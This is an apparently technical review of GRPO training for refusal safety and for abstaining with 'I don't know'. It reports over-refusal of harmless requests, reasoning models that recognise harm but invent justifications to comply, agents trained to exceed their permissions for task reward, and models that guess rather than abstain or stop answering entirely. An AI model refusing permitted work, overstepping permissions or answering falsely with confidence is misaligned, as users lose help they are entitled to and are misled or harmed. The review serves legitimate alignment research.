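In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models on harmful prompts with GRPO and a 0/1 safety reward. In half of the groups of eight sampled answers, every answer was unsafe. On difficult prompts, the share of unsafe answers stayed high throughout training, while the answers became more varied in meaning. Chen and colleagues call this growing variety *unsafe diversification*.

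The unsafe answers seem to be concentrated on particular prompts. In one later run, 24% of the answers to harmful prompts were safe. If that rate were the same for every prompt, only 11% of groups would be all unsafe. The observed share comes from a different run, but it is far enough above 11% to suggest that the model fails nearly every time on some prompts and does much better on others.

Their explanation for the growing variety is the entropy bonus. If all the rewards in a group are equal, only the KL anchor, with weight $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the entropy bonus, with weight $\lambda_H$, still act on the prompt. Chen and colleagues prove that the best distribution over a set of unsafe answers is then

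$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} + \lambda_H}.$$

Whenever the bonus is on, $\alpha$ is below 1, which makes common answers less likely and rare ones more likely. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so $\alpha = 0.5$. With three possible answers, the probabilities would change as follows:

| Answer | Reference model | Optimum with $\alpha = 0.5$ |
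|---|---|---|
| A | 81% | 63% |
| B | 18% | 30% |
| C | 1% | 7% |

If all three answers are unsafe, the bonus makes the model more varied but no safer. If C is a refusal, the same calculation shows the bonus raising the refusal rate from 1% to 7% and the share of mixed groups from 8% to 44%. The rewards can then increase refusals further. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every answer within reach is unsafe. Whether the bonus helps or harms depends on how rare refusals are. Even with the bonus, a refusal with an initial probability of one in a million would be too rare to sample often.

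The weights also limit how far the result applies. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the optimum amounts to sampling whole answers from the reference model at a temperature of 2, which is far more random than usual. The trained models still solved mathematics problems, so training must have stopped well short of that optimum. Without an entropy bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the formula implies no added variety.

Chen and colleagues did not compare runs with and without the bonus, so they did not test whether it caused the variety. Mixed groups could also produce the variety, because a penalty on the most common unsafe answer can move probability to other unsafe answers. In *Beyond SFT* (2025), by contrast, reinforcement learning lowered entropy during unsafe reasoning, and the models became safer. That study measured uncertainty within the reasoning, not variety in meaning across answers, so the two results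 don't strictly contradict each other.

### What plain GRPO achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on three sets of harmful requests and on XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Their summary score, the "safety error", averages all four results, which hides the difference between answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The table separates them. Each cell gives the average rate of harmful answers on the three harmful sets, followed by the rate of over-refusal:

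| Model | Before | GRPO | ThinkSafe | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8%, 0.8% | 33.0%, 0.8% | 5.8%, 2.8% | 1.9%, 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0%, 0.4% | 20.0%, 2.0% | 5.6%, 1.2% | 2.1%, 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9%, 1.2% | 30.8%, 6.4% | 39.2%, 0.4% | 21.5%, 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0%, 0.4% | 13.0%, 25.6% | 24.9%, 1.6% | 8.2%, 0.4% |

Beacon is Chen and colleagues' own method. ThinkSafe trains the model to imitate safe answers, without reinforcement learning.

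Plain GRPO cut harmful answers by three-quarters in the last model, though that model then refused a quarter of the harmless prompts. But it did little for the Qwen3 models. One possible reason is that the DeepSeek models started near 50%, where mixed groups are common, while the Qwen3 models' remaining failures may have been on prompts they nearly always answered. The test scores can't confirm this because they don't show how often each model succeeded on each training prompt.

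The increase for Qwen3-4B comes from one test, StrongREJECT, where harmful answers rose from 8% to 32%. They fell on the other two tests. With 313 prompts, the rise is too large to be due to chance, but the paper does not explain it.

General methods for handling missing signal did not lower the safety error. On Qwen3-8B, the error was 15.5% with GRPO and 16.1% with NGRPO, which adds an imagined right answer to each group. Two other methods gave 16.1% and 16.5%. These differences from GRPO are too small to show that the methods did harm. As with wrong answers in mathematics, penalizing eight unsafe answers doesn't show the model what a safe one would look like.

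### Safe reference answers

Beacon makes four changes to GRPO:

1. It pairs the answer with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It then drops the pair with the smallest difference, leaving six of eight answers.
2. For every harmful prompt, it also trains the model to imitate a safe reference answer, including the reasoning.
3. It rewards answers to harmful prompts for safety alone, and answers to harmless prompts for usefulness and honesty as well.
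4. It adds an extra KL anchor on harmless prompts.

The reference answers come from *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). *ThinkSafe* told each model that a prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, sampled its answer, and kept the answer if a safety classifier accepted it. The model was then trained to give that answer without the instruction. The training data thus contained refusals that the model could write but rarely did without being told to. Lee and colleagues prove that, of all distributions of accepted answers, the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance is the closest to its original behaviour. Adding the instruction shifts that distribution somewhat, but it makes refusals common enough to collect.

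Plain GRPO doesn't use these answers, so comparing it with Beacon doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. ThinkSafe is a fairer comparison because it uses the same prompts and reference answers as Beacon. Beacon had fewer harmful answers than ThinkSafe in all four models, which suggests that reinforcement learning helped beyond what imitation alone achieved.

The choice of judge could also have favoured both methods, because Llama-Guard-3, which filtered the references, also judged the answers to the harmful tests. But the ranking stayed the same when GPT-6 and human annotators judged the Qwen3-8B models. The safety errors were 16.5% and 16.8% for GRPO, 5.3% and 4.9% for ThinkSafe, and 2.1% and 1.9% for Beacon.

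To see which changes mattered, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method on Qwen3-8B:

| Changes in use | Safety error | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Dropping low-contrast answers | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| The same, with references | 2.4% | 14.4% |
| All except references | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| All except dropping low-contrast answers | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| All | 1.9% | 1.2% |

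Adding references lowered the error by 2.8 points, both with and without the protections for harmless prompts. That is about a fifth of the 13.6-point difference between GRPO and Beacon, and most of that difference appears even in runs without references.

Dropping low-contrast answers seems to have reduced the error by ten points on its own, which is hard to believe because those answers have the smallest advantages and so contribute little to the update. The runs may have differed in some other way, such as the reward. The column is also inconsistent. An average of four tests can't be 2.4% when one of them is 14.4%, because that test alone adds 3.6 points to the average. The final row matches the four-test average from the main results, so the rows may not all use the same measure. The references probably helped, but the table is weak evidence of how much.

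### A threshold that graded rewards rarely meet

Chen and colleagues also report that Beacon reduced the number of collapsed groups. They count an all-unsafe group as collapsed if no advantage in it exceeds 0.05 in absolute value. This criterion works with 0/1 rewards.

Beacon, however, uses graded scores from a reward model. After division by the standard deviation, the largest advantage in a group is at least $\sigma/(\sigma+\epsilon)$. For that advantage to stay below 0.05, $\sigma$ must be less than about 5% of $\epsilon$, or 0.00000005 if $\epsilon$ is $10^{-6}$. A reward model's scores for eight different answers will almost never be that close. Exact ties can still occur when all eight answers have an invalid format, since each then gets a reward of 0.

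Switching from 0/1 rewards to graded ones would therefore nearly eliminate collapse by this definition, even if the model learned nothing about safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some unsafe answers can get positive advantages with graded rewards. The share of groups in which every answer is unsafe is a better measure. It also fell, and was lowest for Beacon.

Even with the full method, only 50.6% of sampled answers to harmful training prompts were safe, although the finished Qwen3-8B model gave harmful answers to 2% of the test prompts. This difference may be because the training figure averages over the whole run, or because the training prompts are harder.

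### Protecting harmless requests

References made the model safer but raised the rate at which it refused harmless requests from 10.2% to 14.4%. That rate fell to 6.6% with the category-specific reward alone, 7.8% with the extra anchor alone, and 1.2% with both.

For a harmless prompt, the reward is the smaller of the safety score and the average of the safety, usefulness and honesty scores. Suppose a refusal scores 0.95 for safety, 0.10 for usefulness and 0.60 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.90 for all three. If the reward were safety alone, the refusal would score 0.05 higher, a gap that GRPO can magnify to a full-size advantage. With the combined reward, the refusal gets 0.55 and the helpful answer gets 0.90.

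The anchor covers the prompts where this comparison is missing. If all eight answers are equally helpful, only the anchor limits the side effects of training on harmful prompts. Pulling the model toward its original behavior would be counterproductive on harmful prompts that the original model answered. Chen and colleagues call the anchor "benign-only", but their basic objective already has a KL term for every prompt, so the addition strengthens the constraint on harmless prompts without removing it from harmful ones.

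### Refusals that no longer receive a gradient

Training can correct occasional lapses in refusal only while the training set includes harmful requests. Many developers train on mathematics and code in a separate stage with no harmful requests, so the rewards in that stage do not correct any decline in the model's tendency to refuse them.

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) found that the original models gave harmful answers on StrongREJECT less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models trained from them did so 60% to 95% of the time. Some of these reasoning models were trained only with reinforcement learning, and others had learned from worked solutions. The rates include answers that are only partly harmful, because Yong and Bach used a threshold of 2 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5.

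The models could still identify harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when asked to classify them. Their reasoning often noted the harm but then included an unsupported justification for complying, such as that the user might be a security professional. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to the 1,000 training examples for one seven-billion-parameter model, which then refused more than 95% of harmful requests. They tested this only in supervised training.

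Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, reached the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning with automatic checkers. Across several models and five sets of harmful requests, the average rate of harmful answers fell by 3 points, while it rose by 25 points after supervised training on reasoning. The average hides a difference between models, however. On the largest set, with 1,000 requests, the rates were:

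| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |

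The decline comes entirely from a mathematics model that rarely refused to begin with. The rate rose in all three runs that started from a finished assistant, and the increase for the largest model is about four times its standard error. On the four smaller sets, the largest model's rate hardly changed. The data don't rule out erosion, though it is much milder than in Yong and Bach's comparison.

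Cho and colleagues also prove that safety stays constant if an answer's safety is statistically independent of its success. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour on each prompt can change separately. In practice, the model uses the same parameters for every prompt. The KL penalty in a mathematics run measures drift only on mathematics prompts, so it can limit changes in refusals only indirectly, by limiting how far the parameters move.

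*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) points out that GRPO can reinforce only what the model generates. If a model refuses so reliably that it never samples a harmful answer, even a reward that favours harm can't strengthen that answer directly. However, training on other prompts can, as a side effect, make the harmful answer common enough to sample.

Sometimes the reward itself encourages unsafe behavior. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents could earn more reward by exceeding their permissions. The share of attempts that completed the task safely under restricted permissions fell from 72.9% to 25.0% when training rewarded only the task, and rose to 91.7% when it also penalized violations. The task reward reinforced the violations, unlike cases where safety erodes for lack of a gradient. A stronger anchor would only slow this learning, whereas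 the penalty reduces the reward for violations.

### Harmless requests that are always refused

A group can also consist of eight refusals of a harmless request. The log shows this group as all wrong if the verdict requires answers to be helpful, but as all right if it only requires them to avoid harmful content, even though the model failed to help.

None of these studies reports how often such groups occur, but results from supervised training suggest they could be common. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on refusals of harmful requests together with about 22,000 ordinary harmless examples. The model then refused 96% of grade-school mathematics questions and 99% of database questions. If training with groups of eight answers started from that model, at least 71% of the mathematics groups and 93% of the database groups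 would be all refusals.

Xue and colleagues trace this to harmless wording in harmful requests, such as "Can you help me", which the model learns to associate with refusal. When they replaced the ordinary examples with 248 harmless requests that closely matched the harmful ones, refusals fell to 1% for mathematics and 5% for database questions. The model also became slightly less safe, answering 8.0% of the prompts in one set of harmful requests, up from 1.4%.

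Similarity between prompts also matters in reinforcement learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites work in which refusals spread to harmless prompts whose gradients resemble those of toxic ones. An update that makes refusal more likely on one prompt also makes it more likely on another if their gradients point in similar directions. Harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones are therefore the most useful to train on, but also the most likely to end up always refused.

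Preventing over-refusal is easier than reversing it. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model on images and text with GRPO, rewarding refusals of unsafe requests and helpful answers to safe ones. Over-refusal fell slightly, from 27.0% to 24.3%, while the average score for resisting harmful requests rose from 90.6% to 99.2%. Supervised safety training of the same model raised over-refusal to 98.3%. At that rate, about 87% of groups of eight answers to safe requests would contain only refusals, so GRPO applied afterwards would get little training signal for reducing over-refusal.

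Their reward also shows how a partial score can restore a training signal when every answer takes the wrong final action. The model first labels the request as safe or unsafe, and a correct label earns up to half of the reward even if the final action is wrong. If all eight answers refuse a harmless request but three of them label it correctly, those three get positive advantages. GRPO magnifies this difference, as it does with any side reward, but here the difference favours the right behaviour. The same score may help less with harmful requests, since Yong and Bach's models recognized the harm and complied anyway.

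### Checks during training

A developer can't interpret a uniform group without knowing what kind of request it came from:

| Request | All eight refuse | All eight comply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Little left to learn; keep the prompt | Obtain a safe answer |
| Harmless | Obtain a helpful answer | Little left to learn; keep the prompt |

The log should therefore report a separate uniform share for each of these four cases, because a single safety score can hide a problem. If the score is averaged over equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything and a model that refuses nothing both get 50%.

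When every sampled answer is wrong, the most direct remedy is to add a reference answer, which the model can often write itself if instructed to refuse or to help. When every answer is right, the prompt needs no extra weight but should stay in the training set. Difficulty filters should not permanently remove safety prompts, including harmless ones that resemble unsafe requests. To save computation, a trainer can sample mastered prompts less often, as long as each one returns regularly. Filters that drop groups with a mean reward above a limit such as 0.8 should not apply to these prompts, because they discard the groups that contain a rare lapse.

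Training prompts can't show whether the model refuses correctly on other prompts, so the developer also needs held-out tests of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. These tests matter most in stages without safety prompts, where the training log contains no information about refusals. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests should fail on about three out of 300. An alarm set at eight or more failures would go off in about 1% of tests if the refusal rate were still 99%, and in about 90% of tests if it had dropped to 96%.

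The tests should stay the same from one stage to the next. *Rufus-Air* did not track any single set of tests across all its stages, so it does not attribute changes to any particular stage. If refusals weaken, a developer without a constant set of tests would know that something went wrong but not which stage to repeat.

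## Saying "I don't know": when abstention is one of the sampled answers

A model can always respond safely to a harmful request, but it may not be able to answer a factual question correctly. In that case, the best it can do is *abstain* by answering "I don't know". Whether training teaches this depends on the reward for abstaining compared with the reward for a wrong answer, and on how often the model abstains in the sampled groups.

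### Guessing under right-or-wrong rewards

If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, an abstention earns the same reward as a wrong guess. Suppose the model can't answer a question, and its eight sampled answers are six wrong guesses and two abstentions. All eight rewards are 0, so the model doesn't learn from this group to stop guessing.

GRPO discourages abstention on questions that the model sometimes gets right. In a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, it gives the right answer an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong answer or abstention the same −0.38. Let $a$ be the probability that the model attempts an answer and $q$ the probability that an attempt is right. The expected reward is $aq$, which increases with $a$ whenever $q$ is above zero, so the reward favours guessing even on a question that the model gets right once in a hundred attempts.

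Training on answerable questions can also change what the model does on unanswerable ones. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark. Without access to documents, the model abstained on 15.4% of the test questions before training and on none after training with right-or-wrong rewards. The share of wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 57.2%, far more than the share of right answers, which rose from 40.1% to 42.8%.

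### The hallucination tax

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the same loss of abstention on unanswerable questions. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on a set of unanswerable word problems fell from 30% to 8% after training. The other models also abstained less after training, and none abstained on more than 16% of any of three unanswerable sets.

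Song and colleagues used PPO instead of GRPO, but PPO has the same problem. If every answer to a question gets a reward of 0, a good value model predicts 0, and the advantages vanish as they do in GRPO.

To repair the damage, they had another model, o3-mini, rewrite solvable problems so that they became unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. On these problems only "I don't know" earned the reward. They replaced 10% of the training problems in this way. Each cell below gives the result of ordinary training, followed by the result with the replacement:

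| Model | Abstains on rewritten problems | Abstains on unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 73% | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2%, 90% | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% | 57%, 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 75% | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% | 15%, 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 1% | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% | 57%, 47% |

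The repair worked for three of the four models, but their scores on AMC 2023, a 40-problem mathematics competition, fell by 3 to 8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points and learned almost nothing about the rewritten problems. It began to abstain reliably only when they made up 30% of the data, probably because it so rarely said "I don't know" that training had little to reinforce. Raising the share of rewritten problems to 50% lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems from about 55% to 45%.

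The factual results are weak evidence for Song and colleagues' conclusion that the models, which trained only on mathematics, learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. All of the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on the factual test. A score of 99% could therefore reflect either good judgement or blanket abstention. The training data also contained errors. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewritten problems and judged 87% to be truly unanswerable, so in about one in eight cases, training rewarded the model for giving up on a problem with a solution.

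*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites results from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets, on which training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average across two pairs of models. Ravikumar attributes such losses to rewards and benchmarks that give no credit for declining to answer.

### Labels for unanswerable questions

The simplest change to the reward is to give credit for abstaining only on questions labelled unanswerable. *When Silence Is Golden* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with GRPO on questions about who held a position or was married to whom at a given time. "No Answer" earned 1 if the question had no answer and 0 otherwise. The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model recognized 20% more of the unanswerable questions than a version trained only to imitate examples, but reinforcement learning still carried a risk of overconfidence.

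GRPO can reinforce abstention only if the model already abstains sometimes. *Abstain-R1* (2026) therefore first trains a three-billion-parameter model on worked examples of abstention, which also state what information is missing. It then trains the model with GRPO on the mathematics data from Song and colleagues.

Labels like these describe the question, but a model may be unable to find the answer to a question that has one. Wei and colleagues tried to label questions for their own model by sampling 256 answers to each training question and marking the question as beyond the model's knowledge if none was right. Adding a reward for abstaining on those questions helped when the basic reward was right-or-wrong, but slightly worsened results when the basic reward included a penalty for errors. They suggest that the labels went out of date as the model learned.

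### A penalty for wrong answers

A penalty needs no labels. In its general form, a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer $-\lambda$ and an abstention 0. An attempt that is right with probability $q$ then earns on average

$$m(q) = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda,$$

so attempting beats abstaining when

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The threshold is 50% with $\lambda = 1$, 82% with $\lambda = 4.5$ and 90% with $\lambda = 9$. A developer can choose $\lambda$ to match the harm a wrong answer does, or can adjust the reward for abstaining instead. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) fixes the rewards for right and wrong answers at +1 and −1 and makes the reward for abstaining, $r$, adjustable, which puts the threshold at $(1+r)/2$.

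With three possible rewards, a group without a right answer can still provide a training signal. If four of eight answers are wrong and four are abstentions, GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of −1 and the abstentions +1 for any positive $\lambda$. If the group also has right answers, abstentions get a positive advantage when their reward of 0 is above the group's mean. With $\lambda = 1$, this happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones.

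The threshold describes the behavior that would maximize the reward, but *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient training can produce different behavior, for two separate reasons.

### How normalization moves the threshold to one half

The first reason is the division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of eight is an attempt with reward $r$, and the other seven are abstentions with reward 0. The mean is $r/8$ and the standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{7}/8$, so the attempt's advantage is

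$$\frac{r - r/8}{|r|\sqrt{7}/8} = \frac{r}{|r|}\sqrt{7} = \pm 2.65.$$

The size of $r$ cancels, and with it the penalty:

| Outcome of the single attempt | GRPO | Mean-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +2.65 | +0.875 |
| Wrong, $\lambda = 1$ | −2.65 | −0.875 |
| Wrong, $\lambda = 4.5$ | −2.65 | −3.94 |
| Wrong, $\lambda = 9$ | −2.65 | −7.88 |

In GRPO, the attempt's average advantage is $\sqrt{7}\,(2q-1)$, which is positive when $q$ exceeds 1/2. If a developer sets $\lambda = 4.5$ so that the model answers only when it is at least 82% likely to be right, the updates still encourage any attempt with a better than even chance of being right. Mean-centred advantages average $\frac{7}{8}m(q)$, so they keep the intended threshold.

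The cancellation is exact only when a group contains a single attempt. With several attempts, some groups contain both right and wrong answers, so the penalty has an effect again. For a question with $q = 0.7$ and $\lambda = 4.5$, an attempt loses 0.65 points on average, so the model should always abstain. The table gives the sum of the attempts' advantages, averaged over their possible outcomes. A positive value makes the model more likely to attempt the question.

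| Attempts in a group of eight | GRPO | Mean-centred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.06 | −0.57 |
| 2 | +0.68 | −0.98 |
| 4 | +0.11 | −1.30 |
| 6 | −0.06 | −0.98 |

GRPO raises the rate of attempts when they are rare and lowers it when they are common, so the rate settles in between. Che and colleagues prove that for questions between the two thresholds, this settling point shrinks in proportion to $1/G$ as the group size $G$ grows. For this question and groups of eight, it is about 72%, if only the question's own groups affect it. Group size, which developers usually choose based on cost, therefore helps determine how often the model guesses.

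Che and colleagues checked the cancellation with a four-parameter model that decided whether to answer based on a real language model's internal state. They calculated the updates for penalties of 1, 4 and 9 and group sizes of 64 and 256. When attempts were rare, the penalty made no difference at any point they tested. This confirms the algebra on realistic data, but they did not train a full language model with GRPO and a large penalty to see where its threshold ended up.

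### Collapse into universal abstention

The second problem is that a model may stop answering altogether, even on questions it would almost certainly get right. This can happen with or without the division.

Write the probability of an attempt as $a = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, where $v$ is a score that training can raise or lower. The expected reward is $a\,m(q)$, and its derivative with respect to $v$ is

$$a(1-a)\,m(q).$$

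The factor $a(1-a)$ is 0.25 when the model attempts an answer half the time and about 0.001 when it attempts one time in a thousand, so a model that rarely answers can learn little from its answers.

This would do little harm if every question had its own $v$, because questions with a positive $m(q)$ would move towards answering and the others towards abstaining. But a language model's general tendency to answer affects many questions at once. If most training questions are too hard, their updates lower this tendency for all questions. The model then rarely attempts the easy questions either, and the updates that would reinforce answering them become weaker.

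The training curve looks like steady improvement even as the model stops answering. The average reward starts below zero because the model gets too many questions wrong, then rises towards zero as it abstains more. Under mean-centred advantages, the gap to zero shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time. GRPO shrinks it faster until attempts are rarer than about one per group. At an attempt rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight contain only abstentions. These groups have no reward variance and no wrong answers, so logging code could easily count them as successes.

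The KL anchor ought to prevent this, since a model that has stopped answering is very different from the reference model. But the anchor's pull on $v$ is

$$\beta\,a(1-a)(v-v_0),$$

where $v_0$ is the reference model's score. It contains the same factor as the reward gradient and fades along with it. The total penalty for complete silence is also small. If the reference model attempts 88% of questions, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.12) = 2.1$, and a $\beta$ of 0.001 turns that into 0.002 points. With an average accuracy of 46% and $\lambda = 4.5$, answering everything loses about 2 points per question.

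An entropy bonus fades in the same way. The KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one would not fade, because it grows without limit as the model stops answering, but standard training uses the opposite direction.

Dynamic sampling doesn't help either, because the all-abstention groups it discards contributed nothing to the update. Che and colleagues prove that the average push per sampled answer stays the same, and the filter only concentrates it in fewer updates. At an attempt rate of 0.1%, the trainer has to sample about 125 groups to find one the filter keeps. Any KL anchor acts once per update, so it becomes about 125 times weaker relative to the number of answers sampled. This result comes from a proof and exact calculations. Their planned test with a real model's data failed at the first step, because so many groups were uniform that the filter used up its sampling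 budget.

### Two models that stopped answering

Che and colleagues then trained complete language models, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on short factual questions. In the training set, 80% of the questions were hard (15% to 35% accuracy) and 20% were easy (at least 90%). The model had to start with one of two tokens, meaning "answer" or "refuse", and a refusal ended the text. This let them read the probability of an attempt directly from the model. They subtracted a group average from the rewards but did not divide by the standard deviation, so normalization could not have caused a collapse.

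On 500 easy questions that were not in the training set, the smaller model's median probability of attempting an answer started at 100%. In all three runs, it fell below 1% within ten steps and was at most 0.002% by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not lost the knowledge.

The rewards for the hard questions caused the collapse. When Che and colleagues repeated the runs with those rewards switched off but kept the KL term for the hard questions, the median attempt probability on the easy questions stayed at 100% throughout. At the end of training, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of zero and an anchor gradient of almost zero, while the control's reward gradient was still large.

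The larger model started out more cautious, attempting only 51% of the questions it could answer when it was allowed to refuse. Its attempt rate still collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.01% for about 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median attempt probability on easy questions returned to 100%, but the mean was only 65%, so the model still rarely attempted many of them.

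The theory allows for such a recovery. The model slowly learns from its few remaining attempts which questions are worth attempting, and then answers those more often. Small details can greatly change how long this takes, so one large model's recovery gives little assurance to a developer with a limited budget. It is also a single run, which can't show whether larger models generally recover sooner.

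### Training a confidence report instead

The remedy that Che and colleagues propose is to take away the option of abstaining during training. The model answers every question, and a separate output reports its confidence $c$ that the answer is right. With $Y = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2.$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, a standard measure of the error in a probability. The derivative of the average reward with respect to $c$ is $2(q-c)$, so training moves the reported confidence $c$ towards the true accuracy $q$, and the derivative doesn't shrink just because $c$ is low. After training, the system shows the answer only if $c$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, and otherwise says "I don't know". The developer can change $\lambda$ without retraining.

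The weight $\alpha$ has to exceed 1. Without the first term, a model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it reports 30%, but it could earn a full point by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0%. With $\alpha = 2$, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average, while the deliberate error still earns 1.

With this reward, and with the data and the advantage calculation unchanged, the smaller model improved in all three runs. The share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier error fell from 0.27 to 0.22. The single run with the larger model ended with 98% of questions above the threshold, 94% accuracy and a Brier error of 0.05.

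In these experiments, a small linear layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state for the prompt, so the results don't establish that the method would work if the model wrote its confidence in words. Dividing by the standard deviation also interferes slightly with this reward, because the group's statistics depend on the answer being scored. Che and colleagues therefore advise leaving out the division here too.

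### When to expect a collapse

The theory requires three conditions for the collapse. Answering every question must lose points on average, the decision to answer or abstain must depend on a limited internal signal that the questions share, and the model must be able to abstain during training. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse in the models that Che and colleagues analyse.

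They chose the mix of 80% hard questions to meet the first condition, and restricting the first token made the choice between answering and refusing unusually clear-cut. In ordinary training, a model might reason, give a partial answer or express doubt before declining. Nobody has tested whether the same collapse happens under those conditions. The theory also leaves out clipping, and the experiments cover one family of models and one kind of question.

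The problem doesn't seem limited to this setup. *Honesty Is a Race* cites earlier training in which excessive abstention was temporary under one penalty but became universal under a harsher one.

### Where three-valued rewards worked

The main evidence on the other side comes from Wei and colleagues. Their method, TruthRL, uses GRPO with rewards of +1, −1 and 0, so $\lambda = 1$. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG when the model could consult retrieved documents:

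| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The three-valued reward halved the errors compared with the right-or-wrong reward, and lowered accuracy by less than four points. The model abstained 84.5% of the time on a subset of questions that almost no method could answer.

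The model still attempted nearly all the problems in GSM8K, which was not used in training. It abstained on 2.7% of them and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. A model that had learned abstention by imitating examples said "I don't know" to 91.3% of the same problems.

Che and colleagues see no contradiction with their theory. At $\lambda = 1$ the intended threshold is already 1/2, so dividing by the standard deviation can't change it. They add that documents probably make enough questions answerable for always answering to be worthwhile, in which case the collapse shouldn't start.

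That explanation doesn't cover everything Wei and colleagues did. They also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes the rational threshold:

| Reward for abstaining | Rational threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The last row is equivalent to $\lambda = 3$. The version of the model that always answers is right on only 60% of these questions, so answering every question would lose points at a threshold of 75%. If the training questions were similar, the first condition for a collapse held, yet the model still attempted two-thirds of the questions. It also abstained more when the reward for abstaining was higher, so dividing by the standard deviation had not erased the effect of that reward. Both results make sense if attempts never became rare,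 since the penalty cancels and the gradients fade only when attempts are rare. It is unclear why attempts stayed common here but vanished within ten steps in the other experiment. The documents may help the model tell easy questions from hard ones, and the model may find it harder to learn to abstain every time when it must do so in ordinary language than when it only has to choose one token.

Wei and colleagues also produced a near-total collapse at $\lambda = 1$ when they replaced the language model that judged the answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained model made errors on 3.6% of the questions, answered essentially none correctly and abstained on the rest. A strict checker marks many right answers wrong because of their wording. If it rejects more than half of a model's attempts, abstaining earns the most reward, so even a perfect learner would abstain. This result therefore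 doesn't confirm the theory of fading gradients, but it shows that an unreliable checker can make a model abstain on almost every question even when the penalty is mild.

### Adjusting the advantage of abstentions

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the attempts in a group to set how strongly to encourage abstention. If $n_c$ attempts are right and $n_w$ are wrong, it estimates the accuracy as $\hat q = n_c/(n_c+n_w)$. After GRPO computes the advantages, *TIAR* adds $1 - 2\hat q$ to each abstention's advantage. In a group with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, this raises each abstention's advantage from 0.30 to 0.63.

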